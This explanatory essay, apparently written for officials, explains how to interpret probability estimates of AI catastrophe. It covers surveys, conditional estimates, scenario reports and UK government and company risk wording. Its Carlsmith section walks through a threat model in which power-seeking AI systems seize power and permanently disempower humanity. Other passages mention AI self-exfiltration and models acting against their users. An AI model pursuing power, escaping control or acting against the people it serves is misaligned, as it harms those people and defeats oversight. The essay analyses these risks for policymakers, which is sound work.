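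Small probabilities are hard to estimate partly because everyday experience doesn't help people distinguish a chance of one in a thousand from one in ten million. By contrast, someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows that it is well below 20 billion. People may also pick a figure such as 5% because a lower one sounds arrogant. In titotal's example, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes modestly gives a 5% chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years, when the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

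Data on smaller events don't necessarily help forecasters estimate the probability of a catastrophe. titotal extended the trend line from a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to an attack that would kill everyone on Earth. This gave a probability of three in a billion over 50 years, but a slight bend in the line would make the result 1,000 times lower. A trend line for AI would be even less reliable because AI has caused far fewer deaths than terrorism, and the line would describe present systems instead of the future ones that people fear.

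Survey results also depend on who answers. At the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on such risks, 59 attendees gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. People rarely choose this work if they think the risk is negligible, so one would expect a high median whether or not the risk is high. Selection is also a problem with superforecasters, who earned the title on questions that mostly concerned the next year or so.

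Respondents also influence one another. titotal describes how a well-known thinker's rough guess of 5% could become the moderate position once others start from it. In the 2022 tournament, participants saw any earlier expert estimates before giving their own. Ten experts who say 5% after reading the same report provide much less evidence than ten who reached that figure independently.

### Shares of people mistaken for probabilities

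Survey reports may give the share of respondents who hold a view or the probability that respondents assign to an event, and the two are easy to confuse. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) continues "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities", but the article's own summary is that respondents estimated a 20% chance of AI doing something catastrophic, such as causing a million deaths, within five years. The headline is consistent with four in five scientists seeing no danger at all, whereas a typical estimate of 20% would mean that most of them see a serious one.

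The Forecasting Research Institute made a related mistake when it launched its panel. It asked panelists to predict how their fellow panelists would later judge the speed of AI progress, then reported the answers as the probability of each speed. A panelist who was sure that 30% of the others would call progress "rapid" would have answered 30%, without believing that rapid progress had a 30% chance. The institute corrected its report after readers objected (see the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*).

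A 2026 survey of national security leaders could cause similar confusion. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reports that 61% thought the probability of an AI catastrophe was at or above the maximum they would accept while continuing to push for American leadership in AI. Each respondent set their own maximum, so someone who would accept a 1% risk and estimates 2% counts the same as someone who would accept 30% and estimates 50%. The 61% figure therefore doesn't show how likely respondents think a catastrophe is.

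Other surveys measure what people want. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could hold that view because they put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, because they put it at 1%, or because they worry about jobs.

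### The record of AI forecasts

Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, but similar groups of experts and forecasters have also predicted what AI systems would soon be able to do. Their record is mixed, and their recent errors have mostly been in the same direction.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey of researchers and judged the researchers' predicted timing about right overall. But in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date of human-level AI moved 13 to 48 years closer, depending on the question's wording (IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*).

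In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from roughly the previous 18 months with what had happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. The table shows some of the forecasts.

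| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured in human working time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
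| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd took part in the panel, so he was assessing his own forecasts along with other people's. Forecasters look more accurate on a different set of questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for several tests were close to the results. For example, forecasters expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and it scored 40.7%. Their forecast was much too low on a test of hacking skills, where they expected 62% and AI reached 82%.

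The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions from the 2022 tournament and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. That tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, while Todd looked only at AI. By spring 2026, the superforecasters had come to expect slightly faster progress than the experts on one AI question. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

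### Why a good record on capabilities says little about catastrophe

A forecast of a test score concerns only what an AI system can do. To estimate the chance of catastrophe, a forecaster must also judge whether the system would do something dangerous, whether anyone would stop it and how many people would die. Someone can be excellent at predicting what a system can do and poor at the other judgments. In a small example from Todd's review, most forecasters underestimated AI's abilities but were right that it would not yet have large effects on economic growth and employment.

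The LEAP figures somewhat support the inference that people who underestimated AI progress also underestimated the danger, because the experts themselves think rapid progress makes a catastrophe more likely. But that support is limited. An expert who had assumed slow progress and now expects rapid progress would raise their probability of a catastrophe by 2100 from about 2% to 10%, and the two groups in the earlier study would still have disagreed about most of what happens after that.

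Scores also won't show who was right about extinction. If AI has not killed everyone by 2100, the superforecaster who said 0.38% will get a Brier score of about 0.00001, the expert who said 3% will get 0.0009, and the concerned participant who said 20% will get 0.04. Lower is better, and all three are excellent scores for a single question. If extinction does happen, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Checking whether someone's one-in-a-million estimates are calibrated would take millions of such forecasts.

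Officials will soon face the same problem with forecasts from AI models. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and that researchers still need to learn how this skill declines on unusual ones. The Forecasting Research Institute already publishes weekly estimates of catastrophic risk made by a group of leading models (*Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The models can answer many more questions than a human panel, but their record on elections and wars is no better a guide to their accuracy on extinction questions than a superforecaster's is.

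### What an official can infer from a survey median

An official can conclude from the AI Impacts median of 5% that many researchers who publish in the field, and not only campaigners, take the possibility of an extremely bad outcome seriously. But individual researchers may give very different estimates, those who didn't respond to the survey may think differently from those who did, and the true risk may be far from 5%.

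Comparisons within one survey are safer than comparisons between surveys. The 2026 panel's 2% and 10% came from the same experts, who considered the same outcome and date, so the difference shows how much they think the speed of progress matters. Comparing the superforecasters' 0.38% with the researchers' 5% shows much less, because the superforecasters' figure is for extinction by 2100, while the researchers' figure includes disempowerment and has no deadline.

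A change in forecasts is also more informative when the same people answer the same question twice. In spring 2026, the institute repeated a 2025 question about how much AI will affect society by 2040, on a ten-level scale. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.2 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. An official can reasonably say that these groups now expect AI to have a larger effect, on average, than they expected nine months earlier. The question covered both good and bad effects, so the answers don't show that respondents think a catastrophe has become more likely.

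## Conditional and unconditional estimates in advice to governments

The forecasting panel of 2026 put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These are conditional estimates, but a minister who asks how likely a catastrophe is wants an unconditional one. To give one, an adviser must also judge how likely rapid progress is, and advisers who accept both estimates can disagree about that.

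### The formula

An adviser can calculate the unconditional probability by multiplying the probability of each scenario by the probability of catastrophe within it, then adding up the results:

P(catastrophe) = P(rapid) × P(catastrophe if rapid) + P(slow) × P(catastrophe if slow)

Suppose an adviser gives rapid AI progress a 30% chance and slow progress 70%, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if progress is rapid and 1% if it is slow. Rapid progress contributes 3 percentage points (30% of 10%) and slow progress 0.7 points (70% of 1%), so the overall chance of catastrophe is 3.7%. A second adviser who accepts the 10% and the 1% but gives rapid progress an 80% chance would arrive at 8.2% (8 points plus 0.2).

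The advisers disagree only about how fast AI will improve, but a minister who heard only "3.7%" and "8.2%" would think they disagreed about how dangerous it is. The speed of progress is easier to check over the next year or two. Each extra 10 percentage points on the probability of rapid progress adds 0.9 points to the overall risk estimate.

An official can also use the formula backward to estimate how likely a scenario is. For 2050, the panel's medians were 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress, and the same institute later gave 2% without naming a scenario. Together, these imply about a 25% chance of rapid progress. This is only a rough check, because the formula holds for one person's probabilities but not necessarily for a group's medians. The formula also requires scenarios that cover every possibility without overlapping, and real progress could fall between "slow" and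 "rapid".

### Estimates for a policy decision

An unconditional estimate already includes a guess about what governments will do. Suppose the adviser who said 3.7% thinks there is an even chance that the government will pass a law requiring licenses for the most powerful AI systems, whatever the speed of progress. The adviser's full view might look like this:

| Progress | Probability | Catastrophe without the law | Catastrophe with the law |
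|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | 30% | 14% | 6% |
| Slow | 70% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Total | 100% | 5.0% | 2.4% |

The average of 5.0% and 2.4% is 3.7%, but the minister deciding whether to propose the law needs the two separate figures. The law would reduce the risk by about 2.6 percentage points. If the catastrophe would cost $1 billion, the law is worth up to about $26 million, not the $37 million someone would get by multiplying the loss by 3.7%. Another adviser could also say 3.7% but believe that the law would make no difference, and the minister couldn't tell from the unconditional figure which view an adviser holds. If the minister drops the law because 3.7% sounds tolerable, the first adviser's estimate rises to 5.0%.

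Economists have estimated how specific policies for responding to AI would affect the economy, but not how they would affect the risk of catastrophe. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI specialists, skilled forecasters and members of the public about the US economy in 2030 and 2050. Respondents first gave unconditional forecasts, then forecasts conditional on slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, along with the probability of each. Finally, they estimated how much each of six policies would change economic growth and the share of adults in the workforce.

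The economists' unconditional forecasts stayed fairly close to past trends, partly, they said, because governments would respond to AI. According to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the study, the economists expected a retraining program to bring about 2.76 million more people into the workforce by 2030 if progress is rapid. Although 72% of them supported such a program, on average they gave it a 10% chance of adoption. An unconditional forecast would therefore include about a tenth of the program's expected benefit, and an official who read only that forecast would have no reason to think the program worth funding.

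The best-known estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, such as the researchers' 5% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, came from questions that did not specify a policy, so an official can't use either figure to work out what a law would achieve.

### "If regulated" and "because regulated"

Even a conditional estimate can mislead an official if the condition is a policy. The official wants to know what regulation would change, but "the probability of catastrophe if governments regulate AI" is the probability in futures where governments regulate, and those futures may also differ from the rest in other ways.

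Governments often act because something has frightened them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) expects serious AI incidents to lead to new laws, product recalls and international agreements, and notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power. Strict AI laws may therefore be most common in the futures where AI is most dangerous.

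In a hypothetical set of 200 equally likely futures, AI is dangerous in 100 and fairly safe in the other 100. Governments pass a strict law in 90 of the dangerous futures and 10 of the safe ones. The law halves the risk, from 20% to 10% in a dangerous future and from 2% to 1% in a safe one.

| | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| In the 100 futures where governments pass the law | 9.1% |
| In the 100 futures where they don't | 3.8% |
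| If they passed it in all 200 | 5.5% |
| If they passed it in none | 11% |

The law halves the risk of catastrophe, but governments are more likely to pass it when the risk is already high. A forecaster would therefore be correct to estimate a 9.1% chance of catastrophe if governments pass the law and a 3.8% chance if they don't. An official who compared these figures would wrongly conclude that the law more than doubles the risk. Similarly, hospital patients are more likely to die than people at home because they are sicker to begin with.

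The mistake can also make a law look more effective than it is. Countries that regulate AI may also have more cautious companies and better-funded inspectors. The risk would then be lower where the law exists, even if the law had no effect.

In a study by Karger and colleagues, experts expected the share of American adults in the workforce to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 if AI progressed rapidly. They attributed only about half of that fall, equivalent to around 10 million jobs, to AI. Their forecast for rapid progress therefore also includes the effects of other causes.

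An adviser can avoid the problem by asking forecasters a question such as "Suppose parliament passed this bill next month for reasons unrelated to any new evidence about AI. How would that change the probability of catastrophe?" Karger and colleagues similarly asked for the effect of each policy rather than for a forecast in futures where that policy exists.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Some forecasters break a catastrophe into a chain of steps, each of which must happen for the next to matter. They estimate the probability of each step assuming all the earlier ones have happened, then multiply the probabilities. Joseph Carlsmith wrote the best-known estimate of this kind while working at the foundation Open Philanthropy. It covers one type of disaster, in which AI systems seize power from humans by 2070.

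| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at powerful tasks, such as research or strategy, and that make plans and understand how to gain power | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
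| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This destroys most of the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

An official can see where an estimate like this comes from and change any part of it. Carlsmith invites readers to replace the first number, 65%, with their own. AI has since progressed faster than most forecasters expected, so someone might now raise that number to 95%, which would bring the overall estimate to 7.5% if nothing else changed. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, though the report still shows the original six numbers.

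Carlsmith stresses that these estimates are imprecise. Low and high guesses for each step gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. Carlsmith's own central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on mood and on which arguments seemed most important that day.

The chain also leaves out some routes to catastrophe. Someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or release one by accident. Carlsmith accepts that the result is a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, and suggests adding a percentage point or two. Even the adjusted figure would exclude people using AI as a weapon. An official who reads "5%" as the total risk from AI will think Carlsmith believes the risk is lower than he does.

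Correlated steps cause a subtler error. The 40% for the fifth step should be the probability that AI systems disempower humanity, given that they have already done a trillion dollars of damage. People find it hard to imagine a world with that much damage fully, and may give a number closer to their estimate for the present world. If the disasters in the chain tend to happen together, that number will be too low, and so will the overall probability.

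The number of steps can also affect the estimate. People rarely give a step a probability of 99%, so each added step tends to lower the overall probability. If a forecaster gives 90% to each step, six steps produce 53% and ten produce 35%, although the extra four may only describe the same events in more detail. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith tested for it by reducing the argument to three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak reassurance because Carlsmith deliberately made the two versions agree. In a reply under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith also argued that a single overall guess, made without separate steps, can hide how many things must go wrong.

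*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects to the direction of Carlsmith's calculation. Carlsmith asks what must happen for humanity to lose control, but one could instead ask what must happen for humanity to reach a point where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If that required six things to go right, each with a 90% chance, the same method would give a 53% chance of reaching safety and a 47% chance of failing. The method therefore tends to give a low risk when the steps lead to disaster and a high one when they lead to safety. An official should ask an adviser for both the chance of disaster and the chance of reaching safety, and be wary if the two don't add up to 100%.

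When several people estimate the steps, a few high estimates can greatly raise the average. The essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* reports a survey of 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, who estimated steps similar to Carlsmith's but assumed that advanced AI would exist. Multiplying their average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe. The essay also reports 5,000 simulated results, each found by picking one person's answer at random for each step and multiplying the answers. More than half of the results were below 3%, while about one in 20 was 50% or higher. Their simple average was about 9.6%, but an average that gives less weight to high results was 1.6%.

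The author concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world. But the calculation mixes answers at random, treating a person's answers to different steps as unrelated, which the author admits is a serious weakness. Suppose an optimist gives 20% to each of six steps and a pessimist gives 90%. The optimist's total is 0.006% and the pessimist's is 53%, so the average is about 27%. If the calculation takes three answers from each, the total is 0.6%, which matches neither person's estimate.

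The low typical result is also the wrong figure for deciding how much to spend on prevention. If the risk is equally likely to be 0% or 20%, a government should plan for a 10% chance, as an insurer would. The spread of results is more useful for deciding what to research, because finding out early which is true could save a lot of money or many lives.

### The dispute over emissions scenarios

Climate scientists argued about scenario probabilities two decades before AI forecasters did. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios for future global greenhouse gas emissions, based on different assumptions about population, technology and economic growth. It called them equally valid and gave them no probabilities. The IPCC's 2001 assessment used these scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100, a range from troublesome to disastrous, without stating which part was most likely.

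Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected in the journal Nature that year. He argued that officials could not judge how serious the danger was without some idea of the odds, and that if experts did not provide them, people who knew less would make up their own. Many would treat every scenario as equally likely. Schneider thought it better for experts to give subjective probabilities and explain how little they knew.

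Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that scientists can estimate the probabilities of physical processes from repeated observations, but that the world's social and economic future will happen only once and depends on choices people have not yet made. In their view, probabilities for such scenarios would be expert opinion that looked like science, and could lead officials to ignore uncertainty.

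Schneider's prediction came true the same year. In 2001, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper published a calculation in Science that gave the scenarios equal weight and found a 90% chance of warming between 1.7 and 4.9°C. The scenario authors had not endorsed equal weights, but a reader who wants a probability has to use some weights, and equal ones look neutral.

The problem continued with the next set of scenarios. Many researchers treated the highest-emissions scenario, RCP8.5, as "business as usual", meaning what would happen without new climate policies. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in Nature that it had always been an unlikely high-end case, and asked for scenarios to be labelled with how likely they were. In its 2021 report, the IPCC called the likelihood of such high emissions low, because of changes in the energy sector. By then, researchers had relied on the scenario for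 years in studies of climate damage, and many readers had taken the results as a forecast.

Grübler and Nakicenovic were right about scenarios that depend on the reader's own choices. A government choosing its emissions policy gains little from an expert's estimate of what it will choose, just as a minister gains little from an adviser's 50% estimate for the licensing law. But a small country has almost no influence over how fast AI companies improve their systems, so its officials need a probability for that. An adviser can therefore give probabilities for what the reader can't control and treat the reader's own choices as conditions.

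### AI scenarios and forecasts in 2026

Scenario writers have brought the climate approach to AI. CFG, a think tank in Brussels, took the IPCC's more recent socio-economic scenarios as one of its models for AI scenarios. In February 2026 the OECD published a set by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. It has four scenarios:

- Progress stalls. AI in 2030 can do about what it could in 2025, including tasks that take people hours, but is often unreliable.
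- Progress slows. AI handles well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, with human review of important decisions.
- Progress continues. AI completes many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month.
- Progress accelerates. AI matches or surpasses humans at mental tasks and works toward broad goals by itself.

Hobbs and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and say there is not enough evidence to discount any of them. They assign no probabilities because the future is so uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws on this work and also calls a slowdown or plateau, continued progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible by 2030.

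Officials could cite the OECD paper for very different estimates, because "plausible" could cover a 2% chance or a 60% chance. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if progress accelerates and 1% in each of the other three scenarios. An official who gives each of the four scenarios a 25% chance gets an overall chance of catastrophe of 3.25%. The overall chance is 1.45% if acceleration has a 5% chance, and 5.5% if it has a 50% chance.

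Hobbs and colleagues asked experts what they expected in 2030, and the answers matched the middle two of the paper's four scenarios. The experts had little confidence in their answers and disagreed with one another, but they still thought some scenarios more likely than others. The paper reports this in a short chapter near the end. The executive summary presents the four scenarios side by side, so an official who reads only the summary will miss the experts' expectations.

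A scenario with no probability attached can also become outdated without anyone having to correct it. The OECD analysis uses information up to October 2025, when the best AI systems solved about 20% of the problems in the FrontierMath test. By September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's review of forecasts, they solved 94%. Progress could still stop, but the scenario in which it stalled at the 2025 level is no longer possible. An adviser who had given that scenario a 15% chance would have had to revise the number.

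Scenarios can be useful without probabilities. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) presents five "plausible and stretching" scenarios for testing whether a policy would hold up in different futures. A ministry might find that its plan for AI in hospitals works in four of them and fails in the fifth. It needs to know how likely the fifth is only when deciding whether to pay to fix the plan. Not all AI scenario reports leave out probabilities. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* devotes part of a chapter to the probabilities of its three projections.

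The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives economists' median forecast for US productivity growth in 2030 both unconditionally, at 1.2% a year, and conditional on rapid AI progress, at 1.9 to 2.0%. The figures appear to come from Karger and colleagues' study. They concern total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital.

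Giving officials both forecasts helps them avoid mistaking 1.2% for a forecast of growth with very capable AI. The economists gave rapid progress only a 14% chance, so it had little effect on their overall figure. If growth is 2% under rapid progress and 1.2% overall, the formula implies about 1.1% in all other cases, close to the 2025 rate of 1% given by Wladawsky-Berger (2026). A finance ministry that planned only for 1.2% growth would be leaving rapid AI progress out of its plans.

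The UN panel's main text wrongly describes the 1.2% as AI's contribution to productivity growth, while a footnote correctly describes it as total productivity growth. Because the rate in 2025 was already about 1%, the economists expected an increase of only about 0.2 percentage points. A reader of the main text would think the effect of AI was six times as large.

The two advisers who said 3.7% and 8.2% disagreed only about the speed of progress, but real experts can disagree about its effects too. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about the long-run economy concerned what highly capable AI would do to it, not how soon such AI would arrive. Even assuming rapid progress, the economists' 80% ranges for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7% a year. An official who learned exactly how fast AI would improve would therefore still face most of the uncertainty about the long-run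 economy. The same may be true of catastrophe, since the skeptical and concerned groups in the earlier study also differed mostly about the longer run.

### Conditional claims that sound unconditional

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who want an international ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost every mental task. The title's claim applies to superintelligence built with anything like today's methods and understanding. Many people hear only the second half of the title, as a prediction that everyone will die.

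*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claims that building superintelligent AI with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Someone could be 95% sure that this is true and still give a low probability of extinction. If they think there is a 5% chance that anyone builds such a system by 2050, the resulting risk of extinction is about 5%. If they think there is a 40% chance, the risk is 38%. An official who dismisses the authors as fatalists has overlooked that the claim is conditional, since the authors call for a ban to stop anyone from building the system. An official who agrees with the book should next ask how likely it is that someone will build the system, and what would prevent it.

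A single number from a chain of conditional probabilities can mislead readers when it is quoted alone. Carlsmith gives a 40% probability that AI systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, but only if the four earlier steps in the chain have happened. His probability that all five steps happen is 5.4%. A journalist who quoted the 40% without its condition could leave readers believing the risk is about seven times higher than Carlsmith estimated.

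Scenario writers also tend to use the present tense. Hobbs and colleagues describe the accelerating scenario with sentences such as "In 2030, AI systems can operate with levels of autonomy…". Under the scenario's heading, readers know that this is one of four possibilities. If a speechwriter copies the sentence into a minister's speech, listeners will take it as an OECD prediction. Scenario writers can prevent this by repeating the condition in the sentence itself, as in "If progress accelerates, AI systems in 2030 could…".

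## Probability wording in government and company AI risk assessments

The British government mostly uses the Probability Yardstick, its official scale for probability wording, when it assesses AI and cyber threats. But its statements about an AI catastrophe mostly don't use the scale, and neither do AI companies' published risk reports.

### Cyber threat assessments

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025. The assessment includes the probability yardstick, which the NCSC says it uses for every judgment and prediction.

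Five of the six key judgments contain "almost certainly". One is that AI will almost certainly continue to make parts of hacking more effective, making threats more frequent and intense. An official learns little from this judgment, because even a tiny increase would make it true.

The less certain judgments are more useful. The NCSC considered fully automated, advanced cyberattacks "unlikely" by 2027, which on the yardstick means a chance of about 25 to 35%. It saw only a "remote chance" that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defense by then, and judged that there would "almost certainly" be a divide between protected and vulnerable systems. These two judgments are consistent, because if the chance that everyone has access is at most 5%, the chance that some don't is at least 95%.

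In one key judgment, the NCSC says there is a "realistic possibility" that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defenses lag or stay the same. It gives no probability for that condition, so a minister can't work out the overall risk.

The NCSC's assessment has no confidence ratings, although the professional standards for British intelligence analysts call for them. The closest it comes is the remark that "technical surprise is likely", from which readers can tell that some of the judgments may soon be outdated, but not which ones. An official can't tell whether the NCSC had strong evidence for calling fully automated attacks unlikely.

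An event that is unlikely in each of several periods can be likely over all of them combined. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, first published in 2023, called it "unlikely" that generative AI would fully automate hacking by 2025. If an event has a 30% chance of happening in one period and, if it doesn't happen then, a 30% chance in the next, it has a 51% chance of happening by the end of the second. Someone who reads "unlikely" in each new edition could miss this cumulative risk.

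The NCSC has since extended its forecasts to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*. The title of its December 2026 blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, is itself a reason not to rely on the 2025 assessment.

### How "highly likely" became "will"

The NCSC's 2026 annual review called it "highly likely" that by 2028 at least one ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure would involve AI-powered malware, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). (In a ransomware attack, criminals lock an organization's systems and demand payment.) ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) and the NCSC's own press release, *Cyber chief*, used different wording.

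| Where the forecast appeared | Wording | Meaning on the yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Annual review, quoted by Martin | "highly likely" | about 80–90% |
| Text of the ABC News article | "will likely face" | about 55–75% |
| Headline of the same article | "will face" | no likelihood term |
| Headline of the NCSC press release | "facing" | no likelihood term |

A minister who read only the headlines would think the NCSC was certain. Both headlines also describe a different event from the one in the annual review, because they refer to attacks in the plural, whereas a single ransomware attack would make the review's forecast true.

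The date is also unclear. "By 2028" could mean by the start of 2028, which is about 14 months after the review came out, or by the end of that year. The press release used "within two years", which falls between the two.

The same thing had happened in June. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the defense think tank RUSI, reported the NCSC's assessment that by 2028 attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. The summary of Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* has "will use" instead. An agency can put the likelihood in its own headlines, though it can't control how newspapers edit its words.

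The NCSC also applies the yardstick to facts it can't observe. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports the agency's judgment that China "highly likely" has the intent to use AI against critical infrastructure. China either has that intent or it doesn't, so the 80–90% range that the phrase stands for expresses only epistemic uncertainty. The scale works just as well here, though a reader might take the phrase as a forecast of an attack.

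### The most severe risks get the vaguest words

The UK government paper on generative AI includes the yardstick's numerical ranges but, like the NCSC's assessment, gives no confidence ratings. It uses the yardstick's terms mainly for forecasts about common harms and the AI industry. For example, it describes it as "highly likely" that criminals' use of generative AI will accelerate fraud and ransomware, and "highly unlikely" that open-source models will overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025.

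The paper uses words outside the scale for the most severe harm on its list. Generative AI "can be used" to assemble knowledge for chemical, biological and radiological attacks, and it "could accelerate" the fall in the barriers to such attacks. Neither phrase gives a probability. The summary's conclusion that "the aggregate risk is significant" combines fraud, disinformation and weapons in one judgment, also without a scale term. A fraud minister and a defense minister could both agree with it while worrying about different harms.

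The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, carries a notice that it is not government policy. A companion paper by GO-Science, the government's science office, described scenarios for AI up to 2030. It found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems, but added that many experts considered the likelihood very low. "Very low" is not a term from the probability yardstick, and it reports those experts' views, not the government's own estimate. Quoting either paper as the government's position on catastrophe would overstate what it says.

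### National risk assessments

The National Risk Register is the public version of the British government's assessment of the most serious risks to the country. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for an earlier edition, departments first describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk. For accidents and natural hazards, they estimate the percentage chance of that scenario occurring within five years, then convert it to a score from 1 to 5. For malicious risks such as terrorism, the period is two years. Assessors weigh attackers' intent against their capability and use the yardstick to calculate the score.

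The register's scores separate small probabilities better than the yardstick does. In the 2023 edition, the lowest three scores divided the range below 5%, which is all a "remote chance" on the yardstick. The highest score started at 25%. The British government could therefore describe an event with a 30% chance as "unlikely" using the yardstick and give it the top likelihood score in the register.

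The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* in July 2026. It covers 95 risks, up from 89 the year before, according to BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026). Defence Online (2026) reports that the update partly reflects AI making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common. In one new scenario, malware makes a water company lose control of its systems, and recovery could take months. The register scores this scenario for both likelihood and impact, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. But the attackers could succeed with or without AI, so the likelihood score is not an estimate of AI risk.

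Loss of control over AI is harder to fit into such a register. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next edition would include it. The minister Dan Jarvis answered that the government kept all risks under review and that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a "chronic risk" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Chronic risks are medium- and long-term problems, and the UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of them, including biodiversity loss. Assessors can't score the likelihood of "AI" in general, so they would need to define an event, such as an AI system copying itself out of a company's control, and a deadline.

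A 2022 US law required an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, and RAND (2024), an American research organization, assessed six hazards, including AI, nuclear war and supervolcanoes. Its researchers expected the risk from supervolcanoes and asteroids to stay the same or fall over the next decade. They were too uncertain about AI to determine "with any confidence" how much its risk was changing, according to a RAND newsletter.

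RAND's conclusion about AI concerns the change in the risk, not its size. It would be true whether the probability of catastrophe were 0.1% or 20%, so officials should not take it to mean that the risk is small.

### Company risk reports

Regulators depend heavily on AI companies for information about the newest models. In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models would act against their users or the company in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and judged this risk "very low, but not completely negligible". In its 2026 report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called the risk "very low but not negligible". A regulator who compares the two can't tell whether Anthropic dropped "completely" because its estimate had risen or only to shorten the sentence.

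None of the three official scales uses "very low" as a likelihood term, and the IPCC uses it for a level of confidence. The phrase could mean one in a hundred to one reader and one in a million to another. The meaning of "negligible" also depends on what is at stake, since a 0.01% chance of losing a laptop is negligible but the same chance of human extinction is not.

Other companies report a category instead of a likelihood. In 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology as a precaution, although it did not have definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. "High" therefore describes what the system might be able to do, and triggers extra safeguards. An official could easily misread it as a high probability of a biological attack.

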